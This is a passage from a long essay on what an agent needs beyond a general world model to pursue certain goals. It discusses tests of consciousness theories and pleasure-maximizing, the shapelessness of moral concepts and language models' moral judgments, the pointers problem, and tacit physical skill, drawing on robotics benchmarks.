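An agent that wanted to maximize pleasure would therefore need a reliable theory of which systems are conscious. Bayne (2025), in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, writes that a 2022 review he co-wrote listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and that a broader count in 2024 found more than 200. According to integrated information theory, one of the two best known, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts influence one another as a whole, and the part of the human brain most important for consciousness is probably toward the back. According to the other, global neuronal workspace theory, the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this process.

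Supporters of both theories agreed to a joint test, which Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Before anyone collected data, the two sides and a group of neutral researchers settled what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. The neutral researchers then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102 and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy.

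Both theories predicted that activity in the brain regions they favored would reveal what people were seeing. Activity in both regions distinguished faces from objects, but only activity at the back of the brain robustly indicated which way a face was pointing. Accuracy from the front was at best 35 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and even that signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

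Workspace theory also predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 electrodes there showed this pattern, although people had clearly noticed the picture vanish. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture stayed up, and 25 of 657 electrodes showed it, enough for that prediction to pass. But the theory also predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronized throughout, and the researchers found no lasting synchronization. This failure is less certain than workspace theory's, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction.

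Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They pointed out that they had tested where and when each theory predicts brain activity, not the mathematical or computational idea at its core. A supporter could therefore keep the core of a theory and change the predicted location. This seriously limits what the results can show about machines, because a machine has no prefrontal cortex and only the core of a theory could apply to it.

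More tests are planned or under way. The University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* mentions a second large experiment on the same two theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing them in monkeys and mice. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes another collaboration, which compares integrated information theory with two other theories and was still collecting data in December 2025.

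These tests may not eliminate many theories. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that rival theories often make the same predictions, so a failed prediction counts against several at once without showing which of the rest is right. In *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, Highfield (2026) reports that the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen think such theories have not proved useful.

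The experiments also provide very little evidence about pleasure. In the main sample that Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined, none of the experiments involved pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and even with their loosest definition they found only 6 out of 57. Feelings may not depend on the regions that Ferrante and colleagues compared. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, describes a proposal that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem. One reason for the proposal is that stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain.

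### As much pleasure as possible

An agent that only wanted to create some pleasure could avoid these questions by improving the lives of people, who nearly everyone agrees are conscious. But an agent that wants as much pleasure as possible has a reason to look for ways to produce it with fewer resources, which may involve systems that are nothing like people.

Suppose a dollar spent on living brains produces one unit of pleasure. A dollar spent on computer chips would produce 1,000 units if chips can feel pleasure, and none if they can't. If the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they can, chips have an expected value of 10 units per dollar. An agent that maximizes expected pleasure would then spend everything on chips, even though it would see a 99 percent chance of producing no pleasure. If it could first find out whether chips can feel pleasure, its expected result would rise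 only to 10.99 units per dollar, so it might not be willing to wait long for an answer.

Experts disagree about what the probability should be. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) quotes a recent *Nature* article in which Seth, Block and Tononi concluded that silicon-based AI "is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. Fleming objects that their definition of intelligence is so broad that it includes every ability cognitive science can measure. On that definition, it's hard to see how any test of a machine's abilities could be evidence that it was conscious.

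Two machines could behave identically but differ in whether they feel. A network that sends signals around a loop 20 times can be copied by a network with 20 layers and no loops, which gives the same output for every input. *Illuminating consciousness* explains that, under integrated information theory, any system with the right kind of causal loops is conscious, whether or not it is a brain. The theory therefore implies that the original network may have experiences and the copy has none. A theory based only on what a system does would give the same answer for both. Talking to the two machines could not show which theory was right, and data about people might not either, if both theories fitted everything people report.

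People hide feelings too, but this is a smaller obstacle. In Ferrante and colleagues' study, software used signals from electrodes at the back of the brain to distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy. The researchers could train the software to do this because they knew what each person was looking at. With enough honest reports from other people, an agent might learn to recognize a feeling that someone never mentions. A similar instrument for computer chips would be much harder to make, because nobody has a machine whose reports of pleasure are known to be true. A language model trained on human writing could describe joy convincingly whether or not it felt any.

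An agent with a good general world model can probably pursue most goals about people's choices, beliefs and feelings after some ordinary further learning. But it would lack important knowledge if its goal depended on a fact that doesn't affect behavior, as the goal of maximizing pleasure may. Few other goals would give it a reason to learn such a fact. A paperclip maximizer, for example, can predict what a computer will do without knowing whether the computer feels pleasure.

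An agent paid to maximize pleasure in systems unlike us, such as machines, still wouldn't know which of them feel. This goal therefore counts at most against the claim about general world models, and only if some experiment could show which machines feel. If no experiment could, then no agent can pursue the goal competently, just as no agent can competently control a hash of the universe.

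## Goals stated in moral and other value-laden concepts

A dentist and a bully may cause the same amount of pain, but normally only the bully is cruel. An agent that wants to prevent cruelty therefore needs to know both how much people suffer and which ways of making them suffer are cruel, and it's hard to say what the cruel ways have in common.

Thick concepts such as "cruel", "fair", "courageous" and "tactful" both describe and evaluate an action, while thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate without describing much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish person also has to put their own interests first in some way. Societies may understand a quality such as courage so differently that they have different concepts of it.

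An agent that doesn't object to cruelty might still want to recognize it, perhaps because someone pays the agent to do so. Some philosophers have given reasons to doubt that such an agent could recognize cruelty.

### Why an outsider might not keep up

John McDowell made the best-known argument in 1981. He imagined an outsider who watches a community apply one of its moral concepts but doesn't understand the concern behind it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

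1. If a moral concept were a neutral description that fits exactly the right things, plus an attitude toward those things, an outsider could learn what the concept covers without understanding the attitude.
2. No outsider could do this.
3. Therefore, a moral concept can't be split into such a description and an attitude.

The first premise is fairly safe, since the outsider would only have to learn the description. The second depends on examples, several of which Väyrynen quotes from other philosophers in *Shapelessness in Context*. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt or to leave a friend off a guest list by mistake, but a painful spinal tap usually isn't. It may be cruel to refuse chocolate to a child who badly wants it, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate may be kinder.

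Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the things it covers share no pattern that anyone could state in neutral terms. If cruelty is shapeless, an outsider who had seen a hundred cruel acts would have no neutral pattern to extend to the next one. Most philosophers accept that two acts alike in every other respect can't differ in cruelty, but McDowell pointed out that this doesn't guarantee a pattern. It would let the outsider judge an exact duplicate of an act already judged, but real acts are never exact duplicates. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that McDowell's remarks were about evaluation in general, so they should apply to "wrong" as much as to "cruel".

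Jonathan Dancy later defended the broader view that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates one of his reasons with a funny remark, whose humor may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it or no reason at all, depending on the situation. Dancy's opponents reply that these changes could still follow rules. For example, humor might count in favor of a remark unless the remark would hurt someone. An outsider could learn a rule like that, as long as the list of exceptions is finite.

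McDowell's argument also allows for a pattern that isn't part of a concept's meaning. People understood the word "water" long before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Similarly, cruel acts might share a neutral pattern that only research would reveal. Väyrynen found no direct argument in the literature that rules this out. The strongest conclusion he had seen anyone explicitly defend was that, for all we know, moral concepts are shapeless. An agent that can do research would have a problem only if no such pattern existed.

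Even a successful argument would show only that the agent must understand the concern behind a concept, not that the agent must share it. Many atheists can tell what believers will find blasphemous, and people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can often predict what others will call lewd.

### Finite learners and their patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the shapelessness argument in their chapter *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. Its abstract describes someone whose verdict on an action changes as they learn more neutral facts about it. They judge the action wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that it also caused many more deaths.

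Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the main argument of the chapter. People meet only a limited number of examples of any concept, but they can apply it to new cases. Someone who has learned the word "game" can usually tell whether an unfamiliar activity is a game. According to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, the best explanation is that the learner has picked up a pattern, which may be complicated and may be a list of alternatives. Chess and tennis both have winners, and tennis and catch both use a ball, so all games could have at least one combination of features from a certain list.

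Tsu discusses four rejoinders:

- *The pattern would have to be learnable.* Jay Garfield argued that people could only learn a pattern that was fairly short and clear, but nobody has produced one even for games.
- *People may learn typical examples.* Dancy cited experiments by Eleanor Rosch in which people took less time to identify robins as birds than penguins. This suggests that people remember features of typical birds, which some birds lack.
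- *People may learn defaults.* John Horty's work suggests that knowing the concept "bird" includes expecting birds to fly and knowing when to drop that expectation.
- *The pattern may be in the people who use the concept.* On McDowell's view, people apply a word to the same things because they share interests, feelings and a way of life.

The first three rejoinders give little support to someone who doubts that a machine could learn to recognize cruelty. Image classifiers use patterns that nobody could write down in a sentence, so a machine can learn a pattern that has no short description. If people learn "cruel" from typical cases and defaults, a machine could presumably do the same. Väyrynen argues that even "horse" and "red" resist definition in terms that don't already presuppose them, yet machines have learned to recognize horses.

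McDowell's reply is more serious. In Tsu's example, an elderly man in a colorful costume dances for his even older parents. Someone familiar with Chinese tradition sees an act of filial piety, but a foreigner who has watched several such dances may not understand why anyone would call them pious. The foreigner could not learn why from the dancer's movements alone, however long they studied them.

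An agent that can predict which acts people will consider pious or cruel can apply those words to new cases without reacting the same way itself. This requires a good model of people, which any agent that works among them has other reasons to acquire. Its predictions will still repeat people's mistakes, because a whole community can fail to notice that one of its customs is cruel. An agent that aims to prevent cruelty, and not just what people call cruelty, needs a way to correct those mistakes.

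### What language models learn from human text

Language models learn from text in which people praise, blame and argue about what counts as cruel. McDowell's argument is about outsiders who have only neutral descriptions to work with, so the models' success with moral concepts wouldn't refute it. But that success shows how much moral knowledge a general model can acquire before anyone gives it a moral goal.

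Models know a great deal about how people judge ordinary behavior. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested how well models could predict Americans' average judgments of everyday behavior in various situations. GPT-4.5's predictions had an R² of 0.89, and GPT-5's had 0.91. Several models predicted the average better than the vast majority of people did. However, the models' errors were systematic, so asking another model may not reveal them.

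Predicting an average is also easier than handling a new case. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) began with 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study, which the models may have seen in training, and found that models' judgments closely matched people's. The match got worse when small wording changes altered a scenario's meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about equally. People also objected to traps for stray cats but not to traps for rats. The study concludes that models generalize from similar wording more than from similar meaning. If so, they are weakest at applying moral concepts to new cases, which McDowell thought an outsider couldn't do.

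Larger models match human judgments more closely on at least one type of moral dilemma. The Moral Machine was an online project that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with the human answers. A model's distance from human preferences fell roughly in proportion to its size raised to the power of −0.1. At that rate, a model ten times larger is about 21 percent closer to human preferences, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained only about half of the variation between models.

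There is less evidence about different cultures. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which models' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas matched people's well in some languages and poorly in others. Another study found that models turned people's leanings into nearly fixed rules. For example, if 60 percent of people would spare one group, a model might spare that group almost every time. Delphi was trained specifically to make moral judgments, using 1.75 million examples that came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. An agent whose goal is to be fair by the standards of a particular village may have to go there and ask people what those standards are.

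A model's moral ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still differ greatly from them. Suppose people rate three acts −4, 0 and 4, and a model rates them −1, 0 and 1. The correlation is perfect, but an agent that used the model's ratings to weigh cruelty against money would give cruelty a quarter of the weight people do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' averages correlated almost perfectly with people's but covered a much narrower range. In the paper's own study of whistleblowers, models reproduced some of the patterns in people's judgments but attributed more public-spirited and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did. Such a model could match people's judgment of one whistleblower but not of another with different motives.

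Irrelevant details can change a model's moral judgments too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) added emotionally charged pictures and stories to moral questions they had nothing to do with. These shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in clear-cut cases. This instability is a good reason not to rely on a single answer. But it doesn't by itself show that a model grasps morality less well than people do, since even the smell of cinnamon rolls can affect people's moral judgments.

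Models seem to hold some of this knowledge in an organized form. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which simple readouts recovered broad moral categories from models' internal activity. It also cites evidence that models endorse a general principle and then judge particular cases differently. All these studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer such mistakes. Even the older models already had most of the knowledge, and it looks as though more examples and some questions to local people could supply the rest.

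### Knowing what is cruel and minding it

A skilled bully knows what will humiliate someone and uses that knowledge against them. An agent could likewise recognize cruelty very well and be indifferent to it, or even seek it out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a person handles moral situations well, we usually infer that they understand and care about what is at stake, but that a language model's good answers don't justify either inference.

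Non-cognitivists tie moral judgment more closely to motivation. They hold that the main purpose of calling something wrong is to express an attitude such as disapproval, rather than a belief. If they are right, an agent that disapproved of nothing could not make moral judgments in the full sense. But it could still predict the judgments of people who do disapprove, which is all it needs to avoid acts they would condemn. As strong orthogonality predicts, it could protect people from cruelty as effectively as an equally able agent that hated cruelty, if someone paid it enough.

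People concerned with AI safety disagree about whether the success of language models should reassure them. Some argue that older warnings were about machines that would misunderstand what people want, and that language models understand this well enough to remove much of the reason for worry. Others reply that they always expected capable machines to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting machines to act on them.

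The measurements support the first group on one point, which is that systems trained on human text learned ordinary moral knowledge easily. They don't show what a model will do with that knowledge. Judging single cases well may also not be enough when an agent searches for the best possible plan. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in a thousand, and an agent uses it to rate a million plans. The model will misjudge about a thousand of them. If some of those mistakes give terrible plans excellent ratings, the agent will probably choose one of those plans, because it picks the plan with the highest rating.

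### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that the conceptually hard part is working out which things in the world values are about, rather than the values themselves.

In its opening example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world no lower than the others. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news broadcasts showing mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person objects only to genocides that reach the news.

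The general problem arises in four steps:

1. Most of the variables in a person's model of the world are latent. People receive light and sound, and from these they infer trees, cars and other people's moods.
2. What the person values depends on these latent variables. If X stands for the variables and u(X) for how good the person considers the world to be, the person chooses the action a with the highest expected value, E[u(X) | a], according to their own model.
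3. The person wants u(X) itself to be high, and not only their estimate of it. Parents want their children to be happy, even at times when they can't check.
4. An agent that wants to help has its own model, with different variables. To pursue u, it has to find out which of its variables correspond to X, if any do.

The person's behavior reveals only part of what the agent needs. Someone who cares about the happiness of strangers they will never affect would behave just like someone who doesn't care. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that an agent can fill such gaps by inferring some values from others. For example, if someone is kind to every stranger they meet and believes that distance makes no moral difference, they probably also value the happiness of strangers abroad. This is a plausible way to learn more from limited data, but it still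 assumes that the agent can identify what the values refer to.

Wentworth considers having the AI describe its possible actions for a person to rank. But people can't work out all the effects of a complicated action, and their models of the world may predict some effects wrongly. An action may not even fit into their model, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. An AI that plans with the person's model will share these errors, while its own model may lack the variables the person cares about.

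For many variables, the problem is probably manageable. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one reveals something about others, so even a very different mind would have a reason to notice them. Wentworth also makes an exception for AI that purely imitates people, because it never has to translate anyone's values into a different model, though it also has people's limitations.

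It's less clear whether cruelty is like trees in this respect. If McDowell is right, an agent that modeled only the physical side of people's actions might find no pattern that matched the word. It would also have to model people's responses before "cruelty" could refer to anything in its model.

### The happiness of ghosts

Wentworth's hardest example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a woman wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, lights incense for them and tries to live honestly because she thinks they are watching. She asks for help from an agent that knows there are no ghosts.

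The agent may still lack some ordinary knowledge, such as whether she lights the incense for the ghosts, to please her family or because she likes the smell. It could find out by asking her or seeing what she does when she's alone. It could also learn what she thinks makes ghosts happy and how she would probably react if she stopped believing in them.

None of this necessarily tells the agent what to do for her. If ghosts were a minor concern, the agent could leave them out and help with everything else she values, because no action can make a ghost happier. But they are at the center of her morality. The agent could drop that part of her goal, keep up the rituals, carry out what her ancestors wanted while they were alive, or promote the honesty her belief supported. She may never have thought about which of these she would want if there were no ghosts. If she hasn't, her goal has no settled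 meaning in a world without them, just as the diamond maximizer's goal didn't settle whether carbon-14 counts.

Predicting her reaction may not settle the question either. If the agent told her the truth tomorrow, she might give up honesty in despair, and later be glad that nobody had treated her first reaction as her real wish. Time and advice could help her decide better, but she would still have to decide. An agent that valued ghosts' happiness for its own sake would have to decide alone.

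Concepts such as fairness can leave the same kind of gap even when no one has false beliefs. Suppose two sisters inherit a house and want to divide its value fairly. One cared for their parents for ten years, and the other is much poorer. An agent could know everything about their lives, and predict what most people would call fair, yet find nothing in the sisters' own idea of fairness that determines how to weigh care against need. It can ask them to decide, but their answer may depend on which consideration it mentions first, so the agent can influence the value it's trying to serve.

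## Physical skill and know-how that text does not carry

A cyclist who starts to tip to the right steers to the right, which brings the wheels back under the rider's weight. Physics determines how sharp the turn has to be. In a steady curve, the lean angle θ, the speed v and the radius r of the curve satisfy

tan θ = v² / (g r),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rider who leans 10 degrees at 5 meters per second needs a curve with a radius of about 14 meters, and at half that speed the radius must be less than 4 meters. Few cyclists know this formula, and those who do don't use it while riding. Many don't even know that they begin a right turn by steering briefly to the left, which tips the bicycle to the right.

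A good general world model would contain the formula. Philosophers disagree about how much of the knowledge needed to ride a bicycle consists of facts like this one.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is an ability that people show in what they do, and is different from knowing that something is true. If doing anything intelligently required first consulting a fact about how to do it, people would also have to choose that fact intelligently, which would require consulting another fact, and so on forever. On Ryle's view, someone could know every fact about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle.

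Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. This doesn't start Ryle's regress, because people can use a fact without consulting it, as they do when they turn a doorknob. Stanley and Williamson also distinguished know-how from ability, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. But they added that the rider must think of the way of moving practically, not just recognize it in a film of someone else. Critics object that this condition brings back Ryle's distinction under another name.

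Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show by doing something well but can't fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that learning the rule for how sharply to steer a bicycle at a given speed to stay balanced doesn't teach anyone to ride.

On Ryle's view, a model trained mainly on text may know how to write a letter or a program, because it has practiced those, but it has only facts about cycling. On Stanley and Williamson's view, it could be like the pianist and lack only a body, if text can give it the practical way of thinking about movement. If Polanyi is right, writers left out whatever they couldn't put into words, and the model has to get that from somewhere else.

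Machines can have tacit knowledge too. A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, and most of it can't be put into words. In practice, whether a network has a skill depends on whether its training contained that skill.

### A hundred thousand years of reading

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. Robots have far less to learn from, because they need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest reported dataset of this kind held about one year of data, which many people working in parallel had collected in less than a year by steering robots by remote control. At that rate, matching the large model's training data would take about 100,000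 years.

Goldberg considered simulation and YouTube videos as ways around the shortage. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but it is unreliable for handling objects. Friction and tiny changes of shape are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but nobody can reliably recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from it.

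One reply is that people can collect data much faster. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours (over 11 years) of robot data in one year. That is still less than 1/8,000 of Goldberg's target. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of data in four years, but all of it came from robots sorting packages, so it has little variety.

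A better reply is that robots may need far less than 100,000 years of data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate, moderated by Goldberg, in which Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for methods that learn from data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with the designer of a set of robot tests, who had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Robots learned to do both using only cameras, after people had demonstrated such tasks hundreds of times by remote control.

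Robots can also reuse what a model learned from text and pictures. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, which produces movements from an instruction and a camera image. Goldberg's calculation implicitly assumes that robot data must play the same role for robots that text played for language models, and this now looks too pessimistic. Goldberg doubted that learning from data would produce general-purpose robots soon, but not that it would eventually.

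### Giving a language model a body

*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a test that comes close to checking whether a language model needs only a body to be physically competent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm by choosing where the gripper should go, while ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. The model put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It apparently had enough knowledge to move objects around but lacked the skill to fit a piece into place by feel.

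Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

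Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Those three tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. Across all 90 dishwasher episodes, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

A model could keep only the files it wrote during practice, such as notes and code, so anything it learned had to be expressible in words or as a program. The successes are good evidence that a fair amount of physical skill can be expressed this way. But the failures don't show that loading a dishwasher can't be, because five episodes is very little practice.

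Sometimes a short instruction is enough. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. This fits Stanley and Williamson's view, since the model turned a fact into a competent action. But all four language models in the test did worse than a specialized robot controller at general manipulation, including opening doors and pouring. They did better than such controllers at following instructions and understanding space.

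Models are improving quickly on real robots too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. The success rate was 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra and 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No AI had done either in this test before, and 143 earlier attempts to unfold the T-shirt had failed.

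It's unclear how much of this improvement came from general ability. Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers, found a rank correlation of 0.81 between language models' coding skill and their robot skill. But Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 382 points above what its coding scores would predict, which multiplies its odds of beating a rival on a given benchmark by about nine. Playground believes that developers have started training models specifically for robots, though its public results can't confirm this. If Playground is right, the latest gains come partly from extra learning that a general model was not supposed to need.

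### Skill at the right speed

A rider has to make the right correction before the bicycle falls over. If the rider's center of mass is one meter up and nobody steers, a one-degree lean grows to about 11 degrees in one second. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time to think about its next movement. A rider who paused that long could fall despite knowing exactly what to do. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra lasted only five seconds when someone had it control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands per second.

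An agent can use separate parts for planning and balancing. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that is already trained. The controller reacts quickly, while the language model decides where to go. A machine with a fast enough motor and sensors for speed and lean could even balance a bicycle using the equations that human riders ignore.

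Slowness still limits the uses of such systems. Playground found that the best language model fully completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 worth of computation.

### Misjudging what is in front of the robot

Some apparent failures of skill may be errors in perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests models' intuitive reasoning about what they see. Across 8,573 failures by 24 models, perception errors caused 53 percent and abstract reasoning errors caused 5 percent. The two most common mistakes were missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role.

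Perception also caused 57 percent of the failures in *TuringSpace* (2026), where models solved spatial puzzles by clicking and dragging on a screen. Every click and drag landed where the model meant it to, but the models often misjudged depth. A robot with this problem could move its hand precisely to the wrong place. The models also misread the results of their own actions, so seeing those results didn't reliably help them correct their mistakes.

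However, models aren't worse than people at every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) tested distance judgments in real scenes. On questions about whether objects were within a given distance of something, GPT-6 Astra was correct 85.6 percent of the time and people 71.3 percent, although they answered different sets of questions. None of these three studies tested a robot handling objects, so they can't show how often robots drop dishes because of poor vision rather than poor grip.

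### Picking parts in a car factory

Robots do much better at a single job their developers have trained them for. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and packed them in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). One model tracked the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands.

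Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials. If the robot had succeeded in 24 trials out of 25, its true success rate could be as low as 80 percent. Even a true rate of 96 percent may not be enough for a factory. If that rate applied to each bracket separately, the robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only about 44 percent of the time.

The trial is better evidence about how much training a skill takes. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, cites the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, as saying that a few weeks of further training brought large gains and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. A few weeks was enough because the robot started with a model that could already handle many objects. Training has also helped more with some tasks than with others. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing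 a toolbox lid rose from 0 percent with an earlier model to 93 percent, while success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to only 52 percent.

### Whether advice can replace practice

An agent without hands could try to get around the problem by telling an unskilled person what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such advice helps. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, had only internet access, while the other half also had leading AI models. About 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the main series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, but the difference was not significant.

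Polanyi would have expected this result, but it is weak evidence for his view. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis of all the tasks suggests a modest benefit, though it is also consistent with none. The models dated from mid-2025. The overall result also can't show whether people failed because they lacked manual skill or because of bad advice or bad planning.

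### Practice, tools and hired hands

One could reply that an agent without a skill can acquire it, make it unnecessary or pay somebody who has it. For example, an agent that can't ride a bicycle could still get a parcel across town by training a robot to ride, using a tricycle or hiring a courier.

Practice works well when attempts are cheap, quick and harmless, and when the agent can tell how well each one went. A robot learning to handle brackets can drop them all night without hurting anyone. A robot learning surgery can't use trial and error on patients, so it would have to rely on demonstrations, models of the body and surgeons who step in when it makes a mistake. Practice is also slower when each attempt takes a long time, as with an experiment that has to run for months.

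Tools work when the agent cares about a result rather than how somebody achieves it. A tricycle removes the need to balance, and a welding robot in a car factory needs little dexterity because engineers put each part in the same place every time. Goldberg recommends combining learned models with traditional engineering of this kind, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and can collect data while they do it.

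A tool can also contain a skill that its user lacks. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a set of tasks with an off-the-shelf robot dog. Working alone, Claude was about 20 times faster than the fastest team of people without robotics training had been less than a year earlier. Claude had to connect to the robot and write programs for it, but the robot's own controller presumably handled the walking. *Robot-Use Agents* warns that agents using robots this way are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous.

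Somebody still has to know enough about a skill to build a tool that replaces it. In the 1980s, early versions of a home bread machine from the Japanese company Matsushita kneaded dough badly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he stretched the dough in a particular way. The engineers then added ribs inside the machine to imitate that stretch. The company needed access to one skilled baker to make a machine that people could use without a baker's skill.

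Hiring works if people with the skill exist and are willing to help, and if the agent can judge the results. A concert promoter who can't play the violin can still put on a good recital. An employer may also need fewer skilled people as its machines improve. Goldberg reports that Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and that people then help out. At three drops an hour and one minute for each, one person could in principle look after 20 machines, but all 20 would eventually stop without that person.

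### When an agent depends on skilled people

An agent can't buy a skill that nobody has yet, just as the first surgeon to attempt a new operation can't hire someone who has done it before. If only a few people have a skill and need ten years to teach it, a large payment may persuade them to change employers, but it won't increase their number much for a decade.

Even with written instructions, an agent may still depend on people who have the skill. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and all that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Once a laboratory had its own laser and people who could run it, it no longer needed outside help.

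A goal can also specify who must do the work. An agent that wants there to be beautiful violin music can pay a violinist, but an agent that wants to play the violin beautifully itself has to train. An agent that wants vases made entirely by human hands can't replace glassblowers with a machine, however good the machine is, so it depends on skilled people for as long as it has that goal.

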